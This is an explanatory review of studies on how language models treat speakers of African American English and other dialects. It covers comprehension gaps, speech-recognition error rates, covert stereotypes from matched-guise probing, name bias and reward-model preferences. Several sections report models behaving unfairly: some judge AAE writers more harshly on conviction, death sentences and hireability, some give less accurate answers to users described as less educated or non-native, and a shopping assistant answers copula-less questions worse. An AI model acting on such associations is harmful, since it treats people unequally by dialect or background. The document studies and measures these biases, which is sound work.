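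Pan and colleagues tested three dialect rules separately: "it" in place of "there", as in "it's a problem with the car"; "y'all" for "you"; and a dropped copula before a noun. On questions where a rule applied, each accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost with the full dialect. That suggests that a few constructions cause much of the loss, but the same caution applies here, because some of it probably comes from changing a sentence at all.

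### Sentiment in real tweets

Text originally written in African American English (AAE) doesn't need to be converted into the dialect, but it usually has no correct answer, and researchers have to make the Standard American English (SAE) version themselves. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did this for 17,479 tweets. A Gemini model translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE, and six open models labeled the sentiment of all three versions as positive, negative or neutral.

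The second translation helps to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of translation. If a model gives the same label to the original tweet and to the AAE version that has been through two translations, translation probably hasn't changed the meaning much. The study therefore calculates the following, using only tweets whose back-translations AAE speakers judged natural:

consistency = P(AAE label = SAE label, given that both AAE labels agree)

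Even among these tweets, Gemma 3 27B labeled the SAE version differently in 13% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 48%. Without the restriction, the range was 15% to 53%, so translation errors seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

Llama's high figure probably reflects instability more than dialect, since Llama often changed its label even between two AAE versions of the same tweet. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would pass the check by giving both AAE versions the same label a third of the time, and in two-thirds of those cases it would label the SAE version differently. Gemma's 13% is better evidence of a dialect effect because its labels were stable across the two AAE versions. Even so, the result shows only that the labels differ, not that the AAE tweet's label is the wrong one.

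### Whether models recognize a dialect

Oh and colleagues suggest that some errors begin when a model fails to identify which variety of English a person is using. A British shopper who asks for "red pants" wants underwear, but a chatbot that interprets the request as American English will order trousers. The researchers tested 17 models on identifying the variety used in conversations from nine national varieties. The best models were right about 70% of the time. Every model scored below 40% on Canadian English, and Claude Opus 4.1 labeled it American almost as often as Canadian.

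A model doesn't need to name a dialect to understand it, however, and the test did not include AAE. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) provide evidence on AAE in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. They took 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers and asked two models from April 2025 whether each excerpt contained any of five grammatical features. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported features that were really there) and recall (the share of real features that the model found):

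F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 when it reasoned before answering and 0.69 when it did not. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. With the simpler of two prompts, the models missed few features but reported many that weren't there. When the models did not reason, more than three-quarters of their reports of a missing "-s", as in "he come", were wrong. One linguist, who was not a native speaker of African American English, supplied the reference labels, so some of the models' apparent errors may be the linguist's.

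Current models can therefore spot AAE grammar when asked to look for it. The test didn't measure whether they understand features such as the habitual "be", which is harder than spotting them. When the models continued the conversations, between 5.0% and 7.5% of their turns contained one of the five features, compared with 14% of the turns people had spoken. Gemini with reasoning was best at detecting the features and used them least.

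### Open conversation

Most chatbot requests have no single correct answer, so researchers need people to judge the replies. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Eve Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 texts in ten varieties of English and had native speakers of each variety rate the replies. The varieties included AAE, Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Scottish English, along with standard American and British English. According to a summary by Harvey and colleagues, replies to the minoritized varieties contained more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension.

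Asking the model to write in the user's dialect did not solve the problem. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, the imitations in Fleisig's study showed less understanding of what the user had written and were especially prone to stereotypes.

These ratings come from people who know the dialects, so they are good evidence of how the replies would strike real users. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the texts were real writing without matched SAE versions, and topics and tone could differ along with the dialect. A chatbot might sound condescending partly because of what one group of writers was discussing.

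Harvey and colleagues designed their auditing framework to measure something closer to what users want from a chatbot. An auditor picks a chatbot, collects questions that its users would plausibly ask, converts them into other dialects, and compares the quality of the replies. The standard for quality depends on the chatbot's job. For example, a shopping assistant should answer questions directly, while a tutor meant to let students work out the answer should withhold it.

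The audit of Rufus counted as failures both wrong answers and replies in which Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information. Wrong answers were significantly more common for AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than for SAE. The results for Chicano English are less informative because the conversion program left many of those questions unchanged.

Many of the errors came from questions about a specific product that omitted the copula, such as "This jacket machine washable?" In 25 of 36 such cases (69%), Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. When the question included "is", Rufus was wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%). The 36 prompts include versions of the same questions with different punctuation, capitalization and typos, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The failure also affected questions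 in Singaporean English, which also drops the copula, so the problem seems to be with the grammatical pattern, although AAE speakers would still be among the people it affects most.

Harvey and colleagues also built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and instructions posted online as Rufus's own. The imitation had no access to Amazon's catalog, so they could only check how often it expressed uncertainty. Like Rufus, it did so more often when the question was in a minoritized dialect, so a language model can evidently produce part of the gap without any product search. The imitation matched the real Rufus on whether to express uncertainty more than 90% of the time, but two chatbots that usually express no uncertainty would match often anyway.

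### When users say who they are

Experiments on stated identity avoid the conversion problem because the question can stay the same while the description of the user changes. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B factual questions with short biographies of imaginary users, who varied in education, command of English and country of origin. The models tended to give less accurate answers to users described as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

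This shows that information about a user can make a model's answer less accurate, even when the question is clear and the model is able to answer it correctly. Dialect could have the same effect, because it may lead a model to make similar assumptions about a user's education.

The biographies varied education, language and nationality, none of which is a substitute for race, so the experiment doesn't show that stating a user's race also lowers accuracy. A Black American with a degree, for example, would have none of the three traits that lowered it. Results for one kind of identity also may not apply to another, since Hofmann and colleagues found that models reacted in opposite ways to a stated race and to dialect. A direct test would add the user's race to otherwise identical biographies and count the correct answers.

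Fluency can affect replies even if users say nothing about themselves. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help, at different levels of fluency, and gave them to 34 open models. The models did not copy misspellings into their replies, but they mirrored the vocabulary and organization of the request. The least fluent requests got noticeably worse replies than the most fluent ones. The study is about people who learned English as a second language, not AAE speakers. But if a model mistakes AAE for poor English, its replies to AAE speakers could be worse in the same way.

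### Speech recognition

A voice chatbot can go wrong before it begins to answer. Many such systems first turn speech into text, and a language model then sees only the transcript. Researchers measure the accuracy of the transcript with the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

The best-known study is *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. They ran recorded interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In a 20-word question, that would be about seven errors compared with four.

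Koenecke and colleagues found an equally large gap when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The systems' main problem was therefore with pronunciation, which tests of written AAE can't detect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research showing that a grammatical feature of AAE, the habitual "be", also impairs speech recognition. If the transcript replaces a habitual "be" with "is", even a language model with perfect knowledge of AAE will answer the wrong question.

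Newer speech models that learn mostly from recordings without transcripts did not close the gap. Kalvin Chang and colleagues tested four of them in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024). All four made more errors on AAE than on mainstream American English, and their errors increased with the number of dialect features in a sentence.

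Neither study tested a complete voice chatbot, and the percentages from 2020 are too old to apply to current products. Some newer chatbots process the sound directly, without a separate transcript. A word error rate can't measure how well those systems understand a speaker, so an audit would have to compare their replies. Even in systems that use a transcript, some errors are harmless because the language model can work out the missing word, but losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a question.

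## How names and dialect trigger learned stereotypes

A chatbot can interpret a message correctly and still judge its writer unfairly. Accuracy tests don't detect this because they score only the answer. To find stereotypes, researchers give the model pairs of messages that match except for the writer's name or dialect, then ask it about the writer.

### How predicting words creates associations

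Pretraining teaches a model to predict its training text accurately, whether or not that text is fair. If many web pages mock African American English (AAE) as the speech of ignorant people, a model that predicts those pages well will give "ignorant" a higher probability after text in AAE.

A model can associate two words that never appear together in its training text. Suppose "Jamal" often appears near "suspect" and "arrested" in crime reports, and "dangerous" often appears near the same two words elsewhere. Models represent words with similar neighbors in similar ways, so a model can associate "Jamal" with "dangerous" even if nobody wrote that Jamal was dangerous.

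*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) is the classic demonstration of this effect, and *Science* published a later version in 2017. It studied word vectors from GloVe, a program that gives each word a list of 300 numbers based on how often it occurs near other words, in this case in 840 billion tokens of web text. These vectors are far simpler than a chatbot, so they show what a system can learn from co-occurrence alone, without any later training.

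The method adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are much quicker at labeling flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant than at doing the reverse, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association. With vectors, cosine similarity takes the place of speed:

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

Here w is the vector of a name, a stands for each pleasant word in turn (such as "joy" or "friend"), and b stands for each unpleasant word (such as "agony" or "failure"). The effect size then compares two groups of names:

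effect size = (mean s of white names − mean s of Black names) / standard deviation of s across all names

Its highest possible value is 2. The table shows a tiny example with invented similarities.

| Name | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Matthew | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lakisha | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
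| Jamal | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The white names average 0.20 and the Black names average 0. The standard deviation is 0.141, so the effect size is 1.41. Even with an effect this large, the groups overlap, since Matthew and Lakisha have the same score.

Using real word vectors and names from the original psychology experiment, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.41 for the racial comparison, nearly as large as the 1.50 they found for flowers and insects. The human experiment had given 1.17 for the racial comparison, but that figure isn't comparable with 1.41 because it reflects variation among people rather than among words.

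Researchers also tested names from a 2004 field experiment in which employers received nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview offer. The vectors for those names gave effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 with two word lists. The web text and the employers' choices therefore showed the same pattern, though this doesn't establish whether one influenced the other.

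Programs also learn facts from which words appear together. For 50 occupations, a similar score for how strongly each occupation's name was associated with gender had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation. A program can't simply stop learning associations, because it learns what words mean and what the world is like in the same way.

The test left out some Black names because they were too rare in the corpus. The remaining Black names may still have been rarer than the white ones, so rarity could explain part of the effect. The test is also limited because GloVe gives each word the same vector in every context. "Be" has the same vector in "Sue be singing" and "Sue will be singing", so the method can detect an association with a name but not with a grammatical rule.

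Indirect tests of this kind still find bias in language models that avoid saying anything openly racist. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* applied tasks resembling the Implicit Association Test to models that can reason before they answer, and found that reasoning reduced the bias selectively.

### Race cues inside language models

Unlike GloVe, a language model computes a new hidden state for each token from the words around it. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for information about race in the hidden states of three open models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

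The researchers used about 9,900 machine-written statements about minority groups, along with sentences from hospital notes. Some notes stated the patient's race, while others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. For each model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the group from the last layer's hidden states. On the machine-written statements, it picked the correct group out of four about 75% of the time. The classifier also produced a direction in the hidden states for each group, which the researchers interpreted by checking which tokens it would make more probable.

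The researchers then looked for neurons that pushed the hidden state in the same direction. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to its activity. The representation of race was spread over many neurons. One neuron in Llama pointed toward "Jamaica", "Caribbean", "Trinidad" and "Jazz". One in Qwen pointed toward "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation", and another toward "African" and "slavery". Some neurons linked to Black identity also pointed toward offensive racial terms.

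These neurons look neatly organized partly because Hu and colleagues kept only those whose top words clearly matched a group. They note that their method could miss neurons that contribute in more complicated ways. Still, the examples show that a model can store a group's name close to words about places, music and the history of racism.

To test whether the neurons affected the output, the researchers had each model guess whether a patient was white, Black or Asian from notes that only hinted at race. Llama labeled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made this mistake less often, while Mistral more often mistook white patients for Black ones.

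They then changed the neurons linked to the wrong label, multiplying positive activity by −5 and negative activity by 5, so that each neuron always pushed away from that label. Changing the neurons tied to explicit racial terms eliminated each model's most common error. On the patients each model had misclassified, Qwen was now right every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. Changing the neurons tied to countries and languages had less effect. With a factor of 20 instead of 5, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

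These success rates are less impressive than they look. Qwen and Mistral had made only 36 and 21 errors in total. The models also had just three options, so blocking "Asian" left two, one of which was the correct answer, "white". The change may have stopped the models from writing "Asian" without improving how they interpreted the note. The researchers tested it only on patients the models had misclassified, so the results don't show how many correct answers it would have made wrong.

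The experiment shows that altering race-related neurons can change a model's answer about someone's race, but it didn't use AAE or test judgments of character. Yang had shown that dialect can be read from hidden states, but neither study traced a path from an AAE sentence to a word such as "lazy". The main evidence on dialect comes from comparing what models predict.

### How matched-guise probing works

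Hofmann and colleagues put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to each of a list of adjectives as the next word. They did this for 2,019 AAE tweets and their Standard American English (SAE) translations. For an adjective x, the score is:

q(x) = mean of ln [P(x after the AAE text) / P(x after the SAE text)]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.003 after one AAE tweet and 0.001 after its SAE version. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 1.10. In a second pair, the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.004, which gives −0.69. The average of the two logarithms is 0.20, so "lazy" is typically about 1.2 times as probable after AAE.

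Using a ratio cancels out how common each adjective is. "Intelligent" may be more probable than "lazy" after both texts, but the score reflects only how much the dialect changes each adjective's probability. The researchers averaged the scores over several prompts because small changes in wording can affect a model's predictions.

The method can detect associations that a chatbot would never state. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 has the same effect on the score as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, but at the lower probabilities the association would almost never appear in a reply. The smaller rise could still matter if a company used the model to rank people, since a ranking can depend on small differences.

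### Traits, jobs and criminal judgments

The models Hofmann and colleagues tested are now old. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 date from around 2019, GPT-3.5 from 2022, and the version of GPT-4 they used from June 2023.

The researchers took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933, in which participants picked the five adjectives from a list that they thought best described an ethnic group. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' associations matched the 1933 answers best and matched answers from 2012 barely better than chance.

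Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes about African Americans were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. This comparison is less reliable than the finding that the models' associations were negative. Participants in the experiments described African Americans as a named group, and some chose compliments such as "musical" or "loyal", whereas the models responded to individual tweets, some of which contained swearing that the Standardized American English versions lacked. Asking people to describe the writers of the same tweets would give a fairer comparison.

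The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. Averaged over all the jobs, the probability was roughly 4% or 5% lower after AAE, but the effect varied widely from job to job. More importantly, the models linked different jobs to each dialect. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs most associated with SAE, while cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian were among those most associated with AAE. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, though this relationship explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

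For criminal judgments, the models had to choose between two outcomes with nothing to go on but a tweet.

| Question | Harsher outcome, AAE | Harsher outcome, SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Convict or acquit someone accused of an unspecified crime? | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death or life in prison for first-degree murder? | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Every language model tested on the conviction question chose to convict writers of African American English (AAE) more often. On the murder question, every model except T5 chose the death sentence more often for AAE writers, and T5's different result came from one of its smaller versions.

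The percentages don't predict what a chatbot would tell a court. Hofmann and colleagues counted whichever outcome became more probable relative to a prompt with no tweet, so a "conviction" wasn't necessarily the model's most likely answer. The tweets also had nothing to do with crime, because the researchers left out evidence to measure the effect of dialect alone. Real evidence could make dialect matter less, or it could reinforce a stereotype.

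Larger models predicted African American English text better but had stronger covert stereotypes. This suggests learning a dialect better doesn't remove a model's prejudice against it. The evidence about size is limited, though, because the largest size group seems to have contained only GPT-3.5, which also differed from the smaller models in its training.

### A test of 19 newer models

Newer models still judge African American English (AAE) harshly. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the writer was hireable. This test is closer to how companies and researchers use models than one that measures the probabilities of adjectives.

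One experiment changed only the name in 211 short introductions, using 200 names from five groups. A typical introduction gave the person's name and continued, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The experiment produced just over 4 million answers. A separate dialect experiment used 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages, each written in both African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), and produced 144,402 answers.

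The table compares the two experiments on the same questions. A gap of −0.305 means the share of "yes" answers was 30.5 percentage points lower for AAE than for SAE, or lower for Black names than for white names. The number in parentheses is how many of the 19 models had a gap in that direction.

| Question | AAE compared with SAE | Black names compared with white names |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 (19) | −0.009 (15) |
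| Educated speaker | −0.688 (19) | −0.020 (15) |
| Hireable | −0.305 (19) | +0.031 (19) |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 (16) | −0.060 (18) |
| Poor | +0.078 (16) | +0.005 (12) |

Changing the dialect produces much larger gaps than changing the name, and it shifts hireability in the opposite direction. An employer who tested a model only by swapping names could conclude that it slightly favored Black applicants, even though the same model marked down applicants who wrote in AAE.

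The small advantage for Black names is uncertain. It wasn't statistically significant in any single model. It appeared in all 19 models, which would happen only about once in 500,000 tries if each model were equally likely to favor either group. But that calculation treats the models as independent, even though they were all tested with the same names and introductions and were probably trained on much of the same web text.

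Törnberg suggests that later training may have overcorrected for a well-known kind of hiring bias. That would fit the finding that Arab names raised hireability by 0.076, with significant increases in 12 models. It fits less well with the finding that Hispanic names had almost no effect (−0.001). The models also applied more specific stereotypes, on average rating people with Asian names as more intelligent (+0.043) but less confident (−0.036).

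In some models, dialect affected more than judgments of style. Llama 4 Maverick labeled the writer as having been in prison for none of the texts in Standard American English, but for 22% of those in African American English. For drug use, the figures were 0.4% and 26.9%. Törnberg presents Maverick as an extreme case, so these numbers don't describe the other models.

### How much the dialect gaps can show

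The dialect experiment collected many answers about only a few texts. Asking a model repeatedly about the same introduction shows how consistent it is, but not how it would respond to other texts in African American English. Törnberg's main statistical test correctly accounts for this by averaging the answers for each text first. The test is therefore based on only 15 introductions, and different ones could change the results.

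Törnberg created the AAE versions by applying nine dialect features, including habitual "be", "ain't" and "-in'" for "-ing", wherever the grammar allowed. The resulting texts may contain more of these features than most people would use in an introduction. Each prompt contained ten texts in a random mix of AAE and SAE, so the two dialects usually appeared together, which could have widened the gaps.

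The largest gap, on "professional tone", also has an innocent explanation. The phrase describes a text, and most offices would consider an introduction with "ain't" and "gon'" informal. A person who speaks AAE at home might well give the same answer. Törnberg argues that the penalty has no linguistic basis because AAE follows its own rules. That's true of the grammar, but whether a text sounds professional depends on social convention. That convention may be unfair to AAE speakers, and a model that describes it accurately will still hurt them if an employer uses the answer to choose whom to hire.

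The answers about education suggest the same thing. AAE lowered the share of "yes" answers by 69 percentage points when models were asked whether the speaker was educated, but by only 6 points when they were asked whether the writer had attended university. Much of the larger gap may therefore reflect how the text sounded rather than what the models inferred about the writer's life. Alternatively, the introductions may have given so little sign of a university education that the models mostly answered "no" to the university question in both dialects, leaving little room for a gap.

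Register is a weaker explanation for the remaining results. Hireability dropped by 31 points and intelligence by 18, and those questions concern the person. A hiring manager may reasonably consider how someone writes, but two sentences about quiet evenings at home are little evidence of whether the writer can do a job. An informal SAE version of each introduction would show how much of these gaps comes from informality alone, but Törnberg didn't include one. The best available substitutes are the controls used by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that Appalachian English and noisy text couldn't fully account for the stereotypes.

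Social prestige could also be involved, since AAE signals both race and low status to many Americans. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment that Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji designed to separate the two. They added Nigerian Standard English, a prestigious variety with mostly Black speakers, and Nigerian Pidgin, which has less prestige. A model that responds only to race should penalize both Nigerian varieties, while one that responds only to prestige should penalize AAE and Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English.

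The experiment used 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties. Ten open models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbors and roommates, which also tests whether bias grows as the relationship gets closer. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News. This result is evidence of dialect bias, but it doesn't show how much of the bias comes from race and how much from prestige.

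### Comparing two writers directly

Employers and moderators often compare people instead of judging them one at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested whether comparison affects dialect bias. Three models from 2024 rated the 2,019 tweet pairs that Hofmann and colleagues had used, scoring each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models saw each tweet alone in one condition and both versions together in the other.

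The main measure was Cohen's d:

d = mean difference between the SAE and AAE ratings / standard deviation of those differences

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated tweets separately, all three rated those in Standard American English as more articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. For determination, d was below 0.2. Showing both tweets together generally widened the gaps. For DeepSeek-V3, the average d rose by about 52%, and the number of traits with a d above 0.5 rose from 8 to 11. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini also showed larger gaps on most traits, but the increase was smaller in other versions of Llama.

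The study also reports the average size of the rating difference, regardless of direction. If a model rates the AAE tweet a point higher in one pair and a point lower in the next, the ordinary average is 0 but this measure is 1. It can reveal unequal treatment that cancels out on average. But random changes in the ratings also raise it, and it can't be negative, so a positive value alone isn't evidence of bias against AAE.

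Larger gaps in direct comparisons don't necessarily mean the model is more prejudiced. When two tweets mean the same thing, there is almost nothing to rate except the wording, so a model may exaggerate any difference. The SAE versions were also more formal and contained less swearing, and both differences stand out more when the texts are side by side. Pairing formal and informal SAE tweets would have shown how much a contrast widens the gap in ratings even when the dialect is the same. Real applicants also differ in experience and skills, which could reduce the effect of dialect on the ratings.

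The researchers then labeled the tweets as SAE or AAVE. In direct comparisons, the labels increased the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers see this as contradicting the finding by Hofmann and colleagues that overt stereotypes were more positive than covert ones. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing a tweet, while this study showed the tweet and named its dialect. A model could speak well of Black people in general and still rate a tweet lower when a label draws attention to its dialect. When the models rated tweets separately, the labels reduced the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

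The team also tried to remove the bias from Llama-3.1-8B by training it further to give the AAE tweets the same scores it had given the SAE versions. This worked for only about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately. In direct comparisons, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section says the gaps for both grew. Either way, the training didn't reliably carry over to direct comparisons, possibly because the model was trained only on single tweets. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording and between runs.

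### What a name adds

A name is a weaker race cue than a dialect, and it also carries other information. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked small open models which of two first names better fit the blank in a sentence. One sentence was about someone hoping to save more for retirement, and another about someone starting high school. The study reports 300,000 answers from five models, although its abstract mentions six.

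The study estimated how five influences changed the odds of choosing a name. The table gives the smallest and largest effects among the models, calculated from the study's coefficients. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and a value below 1 means the preference reversed.

| Influence on the choice | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appearing first | 2.5 | 22.1 |
| Being female instead of male | 1.3 | 2.2 |
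| Being from an older generation | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| Being more popular | 1.03 | 1.8 |
| Being more strongly associated with white people | 0.94 | 1.2 |

Race had the smallest effect, and the preference for white names was slightly reversed in two of the five models. Name order mattered far more. If the white name always came first, a preference for the first option could easily look like racial bias, so Bhetwal and colleagues randomized the order.

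The experiment was better suited to detecting age and gender than race. The researchers paired names from the 1980s with names from the 2010s, and male names with female ones, but not Black names with white ones. They drew from the 500 most popular names for each decade and gender, which probably include few distinctively Black names. Many of the sentences also gave clues about age, such as a 45th birthday or a high school reunion, which made a name's generation relevant. The small effect of race is therefore specific to this task and shouldn't reassure an employer.

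The results expose a problem in other name experiments. Törnberg's list of Black names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older woman as well as a Black one. If models respond to age more than race, age could explain some of the differences in that study. The list of white names also includes older ones, such as Peggy and Willard, but Törnberg matched each pair by gender, not generation. A cleaner test would match names for age and popularity and vary only race.

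Real messages can also contain several cues. A job applicant named Lamont who writes in AAE gives a model both a name and a dialect. These cues had opposite effects on hireability in Törnberg's experiments, which tested them separately, so the results can't show whether the name would soften the penalty for dialect or make the model more likely to apply a stereotype.

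## What preference training does to racial bias

The 19 models in Törnberg's experiments slightly favored job applicants with Black names but marked down applicants who wrote in African American English (AAE). Preference training could contribute to this split. People who rate a chatbot's replies can spot a slur, but they are unlikely to notice that the chatbot would have treated the same request better if it had been written in Standard American English. The raters' own reactions to AAE can also affect the training.

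### How choices become a reward

Preference training starts with a prompt and two replies. A rater picks the better reply, and the developer collects many thousands of these choices. A reward model then learns to give each reply a score, r, that fits the choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

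Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen by a rater. If one scores a point higher, its chance rises to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and applies the same formula to the chatbot's own probabilities.

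### How a slight preference becomes a strong push

Suppose ten raters compare replies that say the same thing in SAE and in AAE. If one rater always picks SAE and the other nine choose at random, SAE wins 55% of the time on average. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the SAE reply ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher.

Reinforcement learning can turn this small difference into a large change in behavior. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving away from what it did before, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches its ideal result, then:

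odds of SAE after training = odds of SAE before training × e^(0.20/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds rise 7.4-fold, so a chatbot that had used the two dialects equally often would use SAE 88% of the time. With β = 0.05, it would use SAE 98% of the time. The rate can far exceed the raters' 55% because training rewards high scores, and the SAE reply always scores slightly higher.

Unlike in the example, raters seldom see replies that differ only in dialect, because chatbots rarely write AAE unless asked. The scores a reward model gives AAE therefore depend on how it generalizes from raters' other choices, such as a preference for formal wording, and researchers have to measure them.

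### Seventeen reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Five were chatbots trained with DPO, whose own probabilities can serve as scores. The test used 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply. Two rule-based programs converted the prompts and both replies into AAE, one by changing the grammar and the other by changing spellings to imitate pronunciation.

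A reward model is accurate on this test when it scores the better reply higher. Accuracy was between 70% and 89% on the original text and lower on the AAE version for all 17 models. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant.

Some of the errors involved safety. One model correctly ranked a refusal above a reply that gave a PIN, "1234", when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it reversed the ranking for "What my partner iPhone PIN?". When someone asked in SAE where to euthanize a sick dog, another model ranked sympathy and a suggestion to see a vet above a flat refusal, but it ranked the refusal higher for the AAE version. Mire and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

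The conversion may have caused part of the drop. In one AAE reply, the spelling program changed "upload" to "uploat", which few people would type. In an earlier check, AAE speakers studying linguistics rated the program's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also assumed that the better reply stayed better after conversion. Adding a similar number of misspellings to the SAE text would show how much of the drop comes from odd spelling alone.

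A lack of training examples could also contribute. Mire and colleagues ran the 2016 dialect classifier on the public preference datasets behind these models and found little AAE. That classifier is unreliable, but the datasets probably do contain little AAE, since so little reaches the pretraining corpora.

### The conflicting result on human writing

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that the models gave to AAE and SAE versions of the same text. On the converted RewardBench replies, every model scored SAE higher on average, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) between 0.44 and 1.03. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. The table gives the results for six of the models. A positive d means that SAE scored higher.

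| Reward model | Accuracy in SAE | Change in AAE (points) | d, converted text | d, human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79% | −2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 80% | −4 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 89% | −4 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 82% | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 72% | −5 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 74% | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |

The two sets of text differ in format as well as authorship. Most of the human-written pairs are tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, and the reward models scored them without a prompt. These models learned to score answers to requests, so their scores for tweets alone may mean little. The converted replies do answer requests, but their AAE is less natural.

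More reward models preferred the AAE versions of the tweets than the SAE versions, which weakens the claim that reward models penalize AAE in general. The SAE versions were also more formal, which should have helped them if the models favored polished writing. The large effects on converted text could instead reflect lower scores for strange spelling in an assistant's reply. The best test would use preference data written by AAE speakers, with a prompt and two replies in each example. The accuracy result needs the same test because it comes entirely from converted text.

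The third experiment tested which dialect reward models score higher in replies. After an AAE prompt, all 17 models scored the SAE reply higher than the AAE reply, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. This gap was usually only slightly larger after an SAE prompt. Training with such a reward model would push a chatbot to reply in SAE regardless of the user's dialect.

Models can favor different dialects even after post-training. In a multiple-choice test in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the post-trained version of Phi-4 chose the Standard American English continuation of an African American English (AAE) text 59.9% of the time, while the post-trained version of Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time.

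### Which part of later training widens the gap

A biased reward model affects users only if the chatbot trained with it picks up the bias. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found a case in which this didn't happen. They had the Starling reward model score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely followed US opinion polls. The chatbot trained with that reward model ranked countries much as its base model did, and its ranking was only weakly related to the reward model's.

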